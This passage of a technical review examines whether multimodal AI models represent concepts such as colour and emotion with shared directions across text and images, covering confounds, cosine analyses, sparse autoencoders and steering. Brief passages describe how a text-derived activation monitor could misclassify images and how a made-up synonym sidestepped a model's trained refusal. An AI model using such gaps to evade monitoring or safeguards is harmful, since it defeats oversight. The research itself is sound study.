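Models can also confuse different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and built directions for moral, grammatical and economic value by subtracting the vectors for one set of adjectives from those for another. Sentences' positions along the grammatical direction correlated only 0.14 with people's ratings of their grammar, but 0.68 with people's ratings of their morality. But in OpenAI's GPT embeddings, the paper found no confusion between morality and economic value, which had a correlation of −0.06.

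A modest amount of shared pleasantness could explain a small cosine between the text and image vectors. If their cosines with the pleasantness direction are a and b, and they have nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is ab. In UniAR, the text and image vectors for chaos have a cosine of 0.14, which pleasantness could fully account for if a and b were both 0.37. For emotion, where Zeng and colleagues report 0.47, a and b would both have to be 0.69. The matrix can test this explanation, unlike a comparison with random directions, because pleasantness would also raise the cosine between happy-sad in text and clean-dirty in images.

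When an observed cosine of c is partly due to pleasantness, the researcher can remove the pleasantness direction from both vectors. The cosine between what remains is

c′ = (c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For example, c = 0.47 and a = b = 0.5 give 0.29. Estimating the direction requires pleasant and unpleasant scenes that do not differ in the attribute under study. If the text and image estimates differ, removing both is safer.

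Removing pleasantness is a mistake when it is part of the concept, as it is for happy and sad. Comparing equally unpleasant concepts is then a better control. Xing and colleagues' study includes four unpleasant emotions (anger, disgust, fear and sadness). If the text vector for anger is closer to the image vector for anger than to the image vectors for the other three, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant cannot explain the match.

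The choice of subjects can also prevent the problem. A chaotic kitchen is unpleasant, but a chaotic carnival is more fun than a deserted one. If the chaotic version is more pleasant in half of the pairs, the difference in pleasantness between the poles averages out. For red and blue, the researcher could balance roses and sports cars with rashes and warning lights. For sitting and standing, a comfortable armchair could appear as often as a hard bench in a waiting room.

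### The word the model is about to say

When a VLM is shown a red car and asked its colour, the activation at the last token of the prompt prepares the model to output "red". The same happens at the last token of the text prompt "The colour of a ripe tomato is". The two activations will share a direction that makes "red" the likely next word, even if the model computed the answer in unrelated ways. This similarity comes from the shared answer, so it is little evidence of how the model represents the colour.

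The matrix cannot rule out that the similarity comes from the model preparing to say the concept's name. The word "red" goes with red and no other concept, so preparing to say it raises the diagonal cell without changing the rest of the row. Retrieval and permutation tests would both give a positive result.

The confound is most serious in late layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that a model's ability to output the word "bread" is unsurprising if researchers add a direction for "bread" in a late layer. The study also measures how directly each concept vector promotes its own word. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and that token's output vector. The researchers took the dot product of a concept vector with the output vectors for different spellings of the concept's name, such as "Bread" and "bread", and kept the highest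 value. The same measurement would show how strongly a vector for red directly promotes the word "red".

Vectors from image tokens can also raise the scores of particular words, although no answer directly follows an image token. Xing and colleagues took image vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the models and applied the final step that converts activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens generally described the right emotion. The model may represent a facial expression in the same way as the word for it, or it may compute the word early for use in a possible later answer, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

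Zeng and colleagues' sentences largely avoid the confound because they end with the colour word, so the next word will be something else. The risk is greater when the researcher records the activation just before an answer, as often happens in the recall condition. The prompt can then ask for an answer that is the same for both colours. If it asks what kind of vehicle was in the earlier photograph, the model prepares "car" whether the car was red or blue, but it may not retrieve the colour at all. To keep the colour relevant, the researcher can have the model answer A for red and B for blue in half of the trials, and the reverse in the other half. Each letter is then paired equally often with each colour, so its effect cancels out in the average, although the model may still prepare the colour word before giving the letter.

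Another control is a vector for saying the colour word without seeing or discussing the colour. A model will probably give "red" a high score after "The police caught him" if it must complete the idiom "caught red-handed", and "blue" a high score after "once in a" if "moon" must follow. Subtracting the average activation before "blue" from the average before "red", over many such phrases, gives a direction for the answer word that contains little information about visible colour. The researcher adds this direction to the matrix as another row. If the image vector for red-blue is as similar to this direction as it is to the ordinary text vector, the shared word is enough to explain the similarity.

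The formula for removing pleasantness can also remove the answer word, using the difference between the output vectors for "red" and "blue" as the direction. If the text and image vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, it contributes 0.25 to the cosine between them. The correction is most reliable in the last few layers, where activations are close to the form used by the output step. In earlier layers, the model may represent the upcoming word in a different direction, which the subtraction would miss. Removing the output direction may also remove part of the concept, because a model that represents red the same way in words and pictures could well use a direction that overlaps with the output direction. Similarity that remains after the removal is therefore more informative than similarity that disappears.

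## What comparisons of text and image directions have found

Zeng and colleagues made the most direct comparison of text and image directions, because they measured the same eight concepts in three unified models. The table gives the cosine between the text and image vectors for each concept in the middle layers. The number in brackets is a ratio of two distances. For emotion in UniAR, 53× means the average happy picture is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad picture.

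| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 (17×) | 0.19 (15×) | 0.36 (9×) |
| Emotion | 0.47 (53×) | 0.09 (203×) | 0.02 (210×) |
| Age | 0.31 (25×) | 0.07 (33×) | 0.05 (25×) |
| Cleanness | 0.20 (10×) | 0.01 (12×) | 0.08 (9×) |
| Chaos | 0.14 (12×) | 0.00 (23×) | 0.07 (17×) |
| Depth | 0.03 (7×) | −0.01 (12×) | 0.08 (6×) |
| Size | −0.02 (15×) | −0.02 (25×) | −0.01 (11×) |
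| Left-right | −0.02 (40×) | 0.01 (57×) | 0.03 (48×) |

Colour has the highest cosine in every model. UniAR also has clearly positive cosines for emotion, age, cleanness and chaos, whereas in Emu3.5 and Liquid every concept except colour is below 0.10. The cosines also depend on the choice of layers. Liquid's highest cosine is 0.36 in the middle range of layers and 0.51 across all three ranges.

The near-zero cosines for size, depth and left-right may come from the inputs rather than the models. The picture edits for size and depth change how much of the frame the subject fills, which has no counterpart in the sentences. Averaging over image tokens also discards much of the layout. Each depth vector steers both text and images in UniAR, so the vectors are not just noise. They may represent different aspects of distance.

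Shared pleasantness could account for part of the cosines for emotion, cleanness and chaos, and a comparison with random directions cannot rule this out. Zeng and colleagues have published their vectors, so other researchers could calculate the full eight-by-eight matrix of cosines between the concepts.

### Similar directions in separate regions

Two arrangements of the activations could produce similar text and image vectors. Happy sentences and happy pictures might have nearly the same activations, as might sad sentences and sad pictures. Alternatively, sentences and pictures might occupy separate regions, with happy and sad arranged in a similar way within each.

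The distances rule out the first arrangement. For every concept in every model, the pictures of one pole are at least six times as far from the matching sentences as from the pictures of the opposite pole. After centring, the cosine between the average picture and the average sentence for the same pole is negative in all 24 cases, ranging from −0.31 to −0.76. In UniAR, the text and image directions still partly match for five of the eight concepts, even though text and images occupy separate regions.

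The ratios don't measure how well the model shares each concept. An emotion edit changes only the face, so the average over all the image tokens is nearly the same for happy and sad pictures, which makes the ratio large. Left-right has a similarly large ratio in UniAR, probably because averaging loses most of the difference between left and right, but its cosine is −0.02, compared with 0.47 for emotion.

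According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, earlier work on unified models by Serra and colleagues in 2025 found that text and image activations stayed nearly perpendicular throughout the layers. That result concerns whole activations, so text and images could still share directions for individual concepts.

The separation between sentences and pictures can make a monitor built from text fail on images. Such a monitor might measure how far an activation lies along the text vector for happiness and apply a threshold. In UniAR, if the distance between the average happy and sad pictures is one unit, those averages differ by only 0.47 units along the text vector, while the happy sentences are 53 units away from the happy pictures. If the line from the sentences to the pictures has a cosine of just 0.01 with the text vector, all the pictures shift by 0.53 units along that vector. A cosine that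 small is less than one standard deviation for random directions. The threshold from text could then put happy and sad pictures on the same side, and the monitor would need a new threshold for images even though its direction was useful.

### Does UniAR inherit its alignment from the image encoder?

Zeng and colleagues speculate in a footnote that steering transfers best in UniAR because of differences between the models' image encoders. These differences could also explain UniAR's higher cosines. Because UniAR's encoder is aligned with language, its encodings of red and blue pictures may already differ along a direction associated with the words "red" and "blue" before they reach the shared network. Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels, which only have to record what each patch looks like, whether or not it corresponds to a word.

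The pattern across concepts fits this explanation. Any tokeniser that reconstructs pixels has to record colour, but it does not have to make a facial expression easy to read. The cosine for colour falls from 0.60 in UniAR to 0.36 in Liquid, while the cosine for emotion falls from 0.47 to 0.02. The image vector for emotion is noisy in Liquid, but noise cannot explain a drop that large. Layer depth also hints at this explanation, because image vectors steer text best at early layers in UniAR and at late layers in the other two models, as expected if UniAR receives aligned images and the others have to align them during processing.

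But the three models differ in many other ways. They have 8, 34 and 7 billion parameters and 36, 64 and 28 layers, and their developers trained them separately. UniAR divides a generated picture into 16 × 16 tokens, whereas the other two use 32 × 32. At the image sizes in the study, each UniAR token covers more than four times as many pixels, so it can contain more of a smile. Three models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the encoder.

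A controlled test would train several versions of one unified model on the same data and with the same number of parameters, changing only the source of the image tokens. One version would use a language-aligned encoder and another a tokeniser that reconstructs pixels. A third could use tokens built from DINOv2, which represents the content of images but was trained without captions. If the cosines between text and image directions were as high in the DINOv2 version as in the language-aligned one, tokens that represent content would be enough to produce them, even without training the encoder on language.

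An easier test would examine the image encoder directly. Such encoders usually have a matching text encoder, so a researcher could run Zeng and colleagues' pictures and sentences through the pair and compute the vectors there. If UniAR inherits its alignment from the encoder, concepts with high cosines in the encoder should also have high cosines in UniAR. Eight concepts would allow only a rough comparison, but a clear mismatch would still be informative. For example, a high cosine for left-right in the encoder would suggest that UniAR, or the averaging over its image tokens, had lost alignment that the encoder provided.

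VLMs provide some evidence about how much a language-aligned encoder helps align image representations with a language model. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP, which is such an encoder, but still concluded that image representations were not aligned with the language model's early layers. Other researchers have found alignment in the first layer of a different VLM.

### How deep in the network the sharing begins

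Venhoff and colleagues based their conclusion on sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations. If image activations are made of the same features as text activations, these autoencoders should rebuild the image activations accurately from a few dictionary entries. Venhoff's group measured the reconstruction error and the number of active entries for 5,000 examples. For 1,000 examples, they also excluded entries that respond to a wide range of inputs, took the three remaining entries that responded most strongly to the picture, and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture. All these measures converged around layer 18 of 26.

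This standard for sharing is demanding, because an entry for "dog" might respond to a picture of a dog in layer 5 without being one of the three strongest. The language model was also frozen, so training could not adapt its early layers to images. Venhoff and colleagues recommend also studying models whose language component has been fine-tuned.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Neo and colleagues looked for words in image activations. According to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, they used a technique called the logit lens, applying the model's output step to the activations at image tokens. In late layers, patches that showed an object produced words for that object. Early activations are not yet in the form that the output step expects, so the logit lens could miss a concept that text and images already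 share. Venhoff and colleagues raise the same objection, although they also place the alignment in later layers.

Rajaram and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of text and image activations from five layers of LLaVA-Next, between layers 8 and 24. Human raters looked at texts and images that activated a feature, described what the texts had in common and what the images had in common, and judged whether the two descriptions matched. The descriptions matched more often in later layers. The sample contained only about 250 features and individual neurons. None came from the first seven layers, so the study cannot show whether some concepts are already shared there.

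*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* reverses the usual procedure. Instead of comparing a text vector with existing pictures, the researchers used it to create a new one:

1. They computed the text vector for a concept, such as "Jupiter", at one layer of Gemma 3 4B.
2. They started with a grey image and adjusted it over 600 steps to increase the cosine between its activations at that layer and the text vector.
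3. They showed the result to GPT-5, which had played no part in the adjustment, and asked it to name what it saw.

If the procedure could change the pixels without restriction, it could produce patterns that raise the cosine but that no other model would recognize as anything. To discourage this, the researchers built the image from components at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and randomly shifted it and added noise at each step. They then used GPT-5's answers to check that the image contains the concept.

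The experiment covered over 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70 percent of the seasons, half of the activities and 30 percent of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Failure to recognise a concept doesn't show that its text and images are unaligned, because the adjustment may have missed a suitable image.

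Some of these successes are weaker evidence than others. The question to GPT-5 included the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" Guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time, and the 70 percent rests on only those four concepts. Without the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Some images contained the written name of the concept instead of a picture of it, and the researchers did not count how many. A picture of the word "dog" shows that the model connects written words in images with words in text, but it is not evidence that the model represents a photograph of a dog and the word in text similarly.

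The procedure is also easier to pass than a comparison with ordinary pictures, because it searches all possible images for one that matches the text vector and so can amplify a correspondence that is very weak in photographs. The nearest-match test that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran on Gemma-3-27B was much harder, because the correct text vector had to be the closest match among 150. At layer 13, it was the closest for 4 percent of objects, or about six, where chance predicts one.

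The size of the gap between a 4 percent success rate and the later figures depends on the measure used. If we assume that the cosines for matching and mismatched pairs follow normal distributions with the same spread, we can use the success rate to calculate how far apart the two averages are and how often the correct text vector would have a higher cosine than a single incorrect one.

| Layer (of 62) | Correct vector beats all 149 rivals (measured) | Distance between the averages, in standard deviations (estimated) | Correct vector beats one rival (estimated) |
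|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4% | 0.8 | about 70% |
| 37 | 33% | 2.2 | about 94% |
| 53 | 67% | 3.1 | about 99% |

At layer 13, the same vectors would therefore look almost unrelated in a test with 150 objects but clearly related in a test with two. The comparison of apples with oranges in Gemma 3 4B used two objects and succeeded from layer 1. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues consider their own result consistent with early alignment because it was above chance in early layers.

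The success rates for early layers may also be too low, because each text vector came from the last token of the prompt. Recalculating the rates with text vectors from the word's own tokens, as in the synthesis study, would show how much of the rise between layers 13 and 53 comes from the images and how much from the text.

Differences in measures and thresholds therefore explain much of the disagreement. The results are compatible with a correspondence that is weak at the first layer, at least for animals, and becomes strong enough in later layers to pick out the right concept among many. They do not support the claim that sharing begins at a single layer. Differences between the models may also matter, since Venhoff and colleagues' language model was never adapted to images, while Gemma 3's was. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to apply all the measures to the same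 model and inputs.

Results for the middle layers still conflict. In Gemma 3 4B, GPT-5 recognised almost none of the images synthesised from layers 15 and 20 of 34, and recognition partly recovered in later layers for only some categories. In Gemma-3-27B, the correct text vector already ranked first for a third of the objects at a similar relative depth. InternVL 3 8B had no such drop in recognition for animals. The researchers suspect that increasing the cosine is a poor way to find images in Gemma's middle layers. The grey-image baseline could also contribute, which could be tested by repeating the synthesis with an average photograph instead.

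The strong agreement in late layers also has limited relevance to the model's answers, because the model makes little use of the image tokens by then. In Gemma-3-27B, the agreement is highest at layer 53, long after the text positions have stopped taking information from the image. Similarly, Rajaram and colleagues found that setting the activations at all image tokens to zero after layer 12 of LLaVA-Next hardly affected the coherence of its descriptions. A fluent description of the wrong picture would also score as coherent, but steering at the image tokens became less effective in deeper layers too. The late agreement may be a by-product of passing every token through the same weights, which gradually convert activations into a form suited to producing words.

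### Features for one modality or both

A cosine of 0.47 between two emotion vectors doesn't reveal what they have in common. Each vector could be the sum of a part p that both modalities share and a part that only one of them has:

s_text = p + t

s_image = p + m

If p, t and m are perpendicular and the two vectors have length 1, their cosine is the squared length of p. The shared part would then make up 47 percent of the squared length of each emotion vector in UniAR and 60 percent of that of each colour vector. (The square of the cosine is smaller because it measures how much of one vector lies along the whole of the other, including the part that is not shared.) But the emotion vectors would have the same cosine if the model used one feature for emotion in text and another, at 62 degrees to the first, for emotion in pictures. Sparse autoencoders can help distinguish these possibilities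 because they break a vector down into features.

Rajaram and colleagues approximated image steering vectors, such as one from hay to pizza, with entries from their sparse autoencoders. About 20 entries were enough to reproduce most of the steering effect. A direction that looks like one concept can therefore consist of many features, some of which might respond to both text and images and others only to images.

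Deciding which features serve both modalities is difficult. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied the final output of CLIP-type models, which have separate encoders for images and text. For each output dimension, they calculated the image's share of the activation in matching image-text pairs. They classified a dimension as cross-modal if this share was within one standard deviation of the average over all dimensions. If the shares follow a normal distribution, this rule classifies about 68 percent of dimensions as cross-modal, whatever the model represents.

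The cross-modal group makes up between 34 and 82 percent of the features in the four kinds of model they compare, but only about 4 percent of the dimensions (44 of 1,024) in an experiment on another CLIP model. In that experiment, removing the 426 dimensions dominated by images reduced image classification accuracy from 77.6 to 75.0 percent. Removing 426 random dimensions reduced it almost as much, to 75.7 percent, so the evidence that the image-dominated dimensions specialise in images is weak.

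A dimension can also respond to both text and images without having the same meaning in each. One dimension that Yan and colleagues examined responded most strongly to pictures of blue water and to sentences about snow and winter. A researcher who checked only whether it responded to both text and images would count it as shared. Rajaram and colleagues avoid this mistake by having raters compare what the texts and images are about.

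Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found that ordinary sparse autoencoders can miss features that images and text share. They assumed that a shared feature has the same average squared activation for images as for text. To encourage the autoencoder to find such features, they added a small reward during training when a picture and its caption activated the same features to similar degrees.

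They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew which features were shared. When the shared features had identical directions in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 for recovering when each feature was active, and the modified one scored 0.52. When the directions differed between the modalities, both scored about 0.82. The reward therefore helped find shared features without creating false ones, at least in this artificial setting.

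The researchers then applied the modified autoencoder to six models of the CLIP and SigLIP type. Entries that responded to both modalities accounted for all of the alignment between pictures and captions, while entries that responded to only one accounted for the modality gap. A few of the one-modality entries acted almost like constants, activating strongly for nearly every input of their modality. Removing the one-modality entries closed the gap without harming the models' performance. This matches the assumption behind subtracting activations, that much of the difference between text and images is an offset unrelated to the concept.

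The result may not carry over to a language model's residual stream. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, whereas the VLMs and unified models in the other studies were trained to predict tokens. The reward may also have influenced the outcome on real data, where the true features are unknown. But Dhimoïla and colleagues show that finding few shared entries in an ordinary sparse autoencoder is weak evidence against sharing. The raters who examined LLaVA-Next may have seen too few multimodal features for this reason.

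The same method could help explain the cosines in UniAR. A researcher would train a modified autoencoder on UniAR's middle layers, using captioned pictures unrelated to the eight concepts, and then express the text and image vectors for emotion as combinations of the autoencoder's entries. If the two vectors shared some entries with similar weights, and each also had entries of its own, their cosine of 0.47 would reflect a mixture of shared and separate features. If they used different entries that pointed in similar directions, UniAR would have related but distinct features for emotion in text and in images.

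## What happens when the concept comes from an instruction or from recall

Zeng and colleagues compared image vectors with text vectors built from sentences that state an attribute, such as "a bus is red". An instruction to imagine a red bus, or a question about a bus in an earlier picture, might produce a different vector. No published study up to late 2026 appears to have built instruction, image and recall vectors for the same colours or poses and compared all three. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came closest by testing whether an instruction to imagine an object moves activations along directions derived from text and from pictures, but they studied whole objects and had no recall condition. The other evidence covers at most two of the three conditions at a time, mostly in different models.

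Results for two pairs of conditions don't settle the third. If the instruction and image vectors have a cosine of a, and the image and recall vectors have a cosine of b, the cosine between instruction and recall can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.60, the value for colour in UniAR, this minimum is −0.28. The vectors in each measured pair are then 53 degrees apart, so instruction and recall could be up to 106 degrees apart. The third cosine is guaranteed to be positive only if a and b are large enough, for example if both exceed 0.71.

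### A shared task without a shared colour

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2025) studies whether a model represents a task the same way whether it learns the task from an instruction, from text examples or from image examples. In the six tasks, the model has to give a country's capital or currency, an animal's Latin name or the word for its young, or a food's colour or flavour. For food colour, the instruction was "The color of the food:", a text example paired "Persimmon" with "orange", and an image example paired a photograph with a colour word.

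The researchers gave a model five examples and recorded its activation at the token that separates the last item from its answer. This activation is the task vector. They then showed the model a new picture without specifying the task and replaced the activation at the corresponding token with the task vector. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched that of the expected answer. The table gives the accuracy on new pictures, averaged over the six tasks, with the accuracy for the food colour task in brackets.

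| Source of the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% (28%) | 9% (23%) | 18% (21%) |
| Task vector from text examples | 32% (53%) | 31% (51%) | 51% (53%) |
| Image examples in the prompt | not tested | 18% (34%) | 43% (41%) |
| Task vector from image examples | not tested | 20% (50%) | 31% (39%) |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14 percent on average and 24 percent for food colour. Task vectors from text therefore work on pictures, and work better than leaving the same text examples in the prompt. Task vectors from instructions, without examples, scored 39 percent on average on pictures and 48 percent for food colour.

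However, the vector for food colour has to work for both a strawberry and a lime, so it can't specify the answer. When Luo and colleagues converted Idefics2's task vectors into words at a middle layer, the top words for the text version were "yellow", "pink", "green", "purple" and "orange". The vector seems to represent the task of naming a colour, and the new picture determines which colour the model names. A model could represent this task the same way in text and images and still have unrelated directions for red in each. A test of red therefore has to keep the task the same and change the colour.

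One of their additional tasks comes closer to testing visible colour because the model must name the colour of a man's shirt, and shirts have no usual colour. With task vectors from written descriptions, Idefics2 answered correctly for 56 percent of pictures, but here too it took the colour from the picture.

The image examples also contain text, because their answers are words. "Orange" and "green" appear in both the text and the image version of the food-colour task, and these words could make the two task vectors more alike. The instruction lists no answers, so it avoids this problem.

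Luo and colleagues gave the same text examples to a VLM and to the language model it was built on, then compared the resulting task vectors. The cosines were 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, but even mismatched vectors had an average cosine of 0.58. The paper reports no cosines between instruction vectors and image vectors. Because mismatched vectors can be this similar, a researcher who compares instruction and image vectors should subtract a contrasting condition first.

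### Imagining one object while describing another

In the fixed-sentence experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B described a picture of one object after an instruction to "imagine" or "do not think about" another. For 95 to 99 percent of the 150 objects, activations at layers 37 to 61 aligned more closely with the other object's text-derived direction after "imagine" than after "do not think about". With directions derived from pictures, the figure was 85 to 93 percent at layers 37 to 53. For an unrelated object, it was 35 to 59 percent. An instruction in words can therefore move activations along a direction derived from pictures.

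The percentages measure how often alignment increased, but not by how much. If alignment increased only slightly for every object, the percentage would still be 100, so the percentages do not give the cosine between an instruction vector and an image vector.

The result for picture directions may also follow from the result for text directions. By layer 53, the nearest text direction to a picture direction belongs to the same object two-thirds of the time, so the two overlap. Suppose their cosine is 0.3 and the instruction moves the activations only along the text direction. The activations then also move 0.3 times as far along the picture direction, although the instruction has evoked nothing specific to pictures. A researcher could test this explanation by removing the text direction from the picture direction and repeating the measurement with what is left.

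The fixed sentence, "This is a photo of a Y", creates another problem. A model told to imagine a pizza may be inclined to write "pizza" after the second "a", and the average over the sentence includes that position. A sentence with no natural place for the object's name, such as "It rained all afternoon", would reduce this effect.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) offers another way to detect concepts that a model has in mind but does not write. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the model's final activations, at the same position and later ones, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

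J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying J(ℓ) by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "red" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "red" now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

In one example, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the lens's output until the last few layers. The lens also detected the concept of a face when the input was a picture of one. A researcher could therefore take the lens's directions for "red" and "blue" and measure how far each condition moves the activations along the difference between the two. Because these directions represent the model's readiness to say the words,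 agreement on this measure alone could come from the shared word rather than from a shared representation of the color. The lens's output is also mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

In the same study, when the model failed to suppress a thought as instructed, the word "damn" appeared in the lens's output. This supports the concern that subtracting a "do not think about" control condition removes part of the effect of imagining.

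It also matters whether the instruction comes before or after the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers ran the same image twice, each time preceded by a question about a different object. They took an object's activations when the question was about it and subtracted its activations when the question was about the other object. The resulting vector represents being the object asked about, whatever its colour. An instruction to count the red shapes, placed before a picture, could add a similar component to a vector for red. Placing the instruction after the picture avoids this at the image tokens.

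### Imagining in writing

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the cue to imagine seeing a caption's content brought Qwen3-32B's representations closer to those of a vision encoder, but only through the text that the model then wrote. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a fried rice dish. Without the cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the captions it represented most similarly included ones about a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the most similar captions were about other foods.

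The cue "see" increased the similarity to the vision encoder and decreased the similarity to an audio encoder, and "hear" did the reverse. Adding ten random visual words to each caption lowered the similarity to the vision encoder, so visual descriptions had to suit the scene to increase it.

The cue also had a small practical benefit. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B captions in place of pictures and asked it 2,334 yes-or-no questions about them. When they first asked the model to imagine seeing the scene, its overall score rose from 64.8 to 67.1.

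These results concern relations among whole captions in two separate networks, so they can't show whether imagining red and seeing red share a direction, but they do support using a fixed sentence in the instruction condition.

### The colour an object usually has and the colour it has now

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared recall from training with visual input in LLaVA-Next-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. They showed the models pictures of objects in their usual colours and recoloured versions, such as a blue strawberry. They asked about either the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") or general knowledge ("What color are most strawberries?").

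| Question and picture | LLaVA-Next | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This", recoloured | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| "Most", usual colour | 84% | 87% | 85% |
| "Most", recoloured | 38% | 47% | 43% |

The models could name an object's usual colour but often failed to do so when the picture showed it in a different one. When the picture shows the usual colour, recall and the picture give the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which one the model used.

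The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, layer by layer, to see when each colour became the leading answer. In LLaVA-Next, the usual colour gained probability in the middle to late layers, and the displayed colour overtook it in the final ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that models rely first on stored knowledge and later on the image. The results from the other two models support this less well. The leading answer changed at least once in 58 percent of LLaVA-Next's colour trials, but in only 25 percent of Qwen2-VL's and 11 percent of Janus-Pro's. Janus-Pro also averaged more changes from the displayed colour to the usual one (0.69) than in the other direction (0.50).

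The logit lens can also miss a colour that is present in earlier layers. Still, if recalled and visible colours appear in different layers, comparing their vectors only at the same layer could underestimate how similar they are.

Golovanevsky and colleagues also computed steering vectors by subtracting the activations for "most" from those for "this", using the same recoloured picture for both. Among trials the model had got wrong, adding the vector changed 90 to 94 percent of answers from the usual colour to the displayed one. Subtracting it changed 46 to 57 percent in the opposite direction. Each vector is an average over objects of many colours, so, like the task vectors, it does not specify a particular colour. Adding it makes the model attend more to the image and take the colour from there.

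The same kind of picture could provide colour vectors for both conditions. A researcher would need objects that are usually red and objects that are usually blue, with each object shown in both colours:

| | Shown in red | Shown in blue |
|---|---|---|
| Usually red, such as a strawberry | A | B |
| Usually blue, such as a blueberry | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average activation in that cell, the two vectors are

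image vector = (A − B + C − D) / 2

recall vector = (A + B − C − D) / 2

The image vector compares each object with itself in a different colour, so differences between strawberries and blueberries cancel. In the recall vector, the visible colours cancel but the differences between the two groups of objects remain, so each group should contain many kinds of object. Using the same pictures for both vectors doesn't inflate their cosine similarity, as long as the errors in the four averages are independent and equal in size. The recall vector would probably be weak, since the displayed colour so often overrides the remembered one, and its noise ceiling would need checking.

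### Pictures a model can recall but not describe

Recall can also depend on whether the model answers in words or in pictures. In August 2025, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them (*Modal Aphasia*, 2025). The generated posters failed about 6 percent of the requirements on the researchers' checklists, and the descriptions failed 45 percent.

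Because little is public about how ChatGPT-5 works, the researchers ran controlled experiments on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They created 600 synthetic portraits, one for each combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory, and gave each a made-up name. They trained the models to generate the right portrait from the name, changing only the language model's weights. Afterwards, the models drew the four attributes accurately but scored barely above chance when choosing the same attributes from a list.

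In another experiment, made-up words stood for single attributes, such as background colour or a shape's position. The models could combine these words correctly in pictures that had not appeared in training, so they had learned more than a fixed set of images. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position in about 97 percent of pictures, but it scored below chance when asked what the position words meant.

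Aerni and colleagues measured only outputs, so at least two explanations are possible. The made-up word for red may activate the model's usual direction for red in both settings, but the model may fail to use it when answering in words. Or the word may activate that direction only when the model starts to generate a picture. The training somewhat supports the second explanation, because the models learned to go from names to pictures and never from names to descriptions. The researchers draw a parallel with the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A".

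Activations could show whether the model fails to retrieve the colour or fails to put it into words. If the difference in activations between the words for red and blue matches the image vector when the model is about to draw but not when it is about to answer a question, the model is not retrieving the colour for the question. If it matches in both cases, the model fails later, when it turns the colour into words. A recall test should therefore record whether the model is about to write or draw.

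The distinction affects safety training too. The researchers taught Janus-Pro to associate pictures of feet with the phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it in text to refuse requests for those pictures. It refused 89 percent of requests that mentioned feet, but only 24 percent of those that used "secondary balance units".

### How much of a picture remains in the activations

To recall an earlier picture from context, a model must keep some information about it. Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Do You Remember?*, claim that a language model's activations contain almost no recoverable visual information. They split images of faces into 1,024 tokens and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, originally a text-only model, to write skin analyses from them. They then trained two decoders to rebuild the images. The decoder that used the tokens' vectors before they entered the language model produced clear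 faces, while the one that used the activations at the same positions after the model had processed them produced noise.

The noise is weak evidence that the information is gone. A decoder trained on faces should learn what faces generally look like, so it should produce a generic face even if its input contains no information about the face. In an earlier run, decoding the activations produced blurred facial outlines, which Yu and colleagues attribute to this general knowledge. Pure noise may mean that the second decoder failed to train properly, perhaps because the activations were on an unsuitable scale. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some visual signal may survive, because a separate measure of how well the activations matched the original image vectors improved during training.

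It's also unclear how much the language model used the pictures. It was trained on 1,000 images with analyses written by another model, and its error was about the same with 50 examples as with 1,000. The researchers judged the analyses by length, structure and terminology, which a model could get right without using information from the face.

Activations in other VLMs retain simpler information, such as an object's colour or type. Savietto and colleagues changed the colour that models reported by swapping one colour's vector for another in the activations, so those activations must have contained the colour in a form that the models used. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, activations from photographs distinguished apples from oranges. An activation can contain "red" or "apple" without enough detail to rebuild the picture, and a test of colour or pose needs only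 that attribute. Training a probe to read skin tone from Yu and colleagues' activations would be a more relevant check than reconstructing the whole face.

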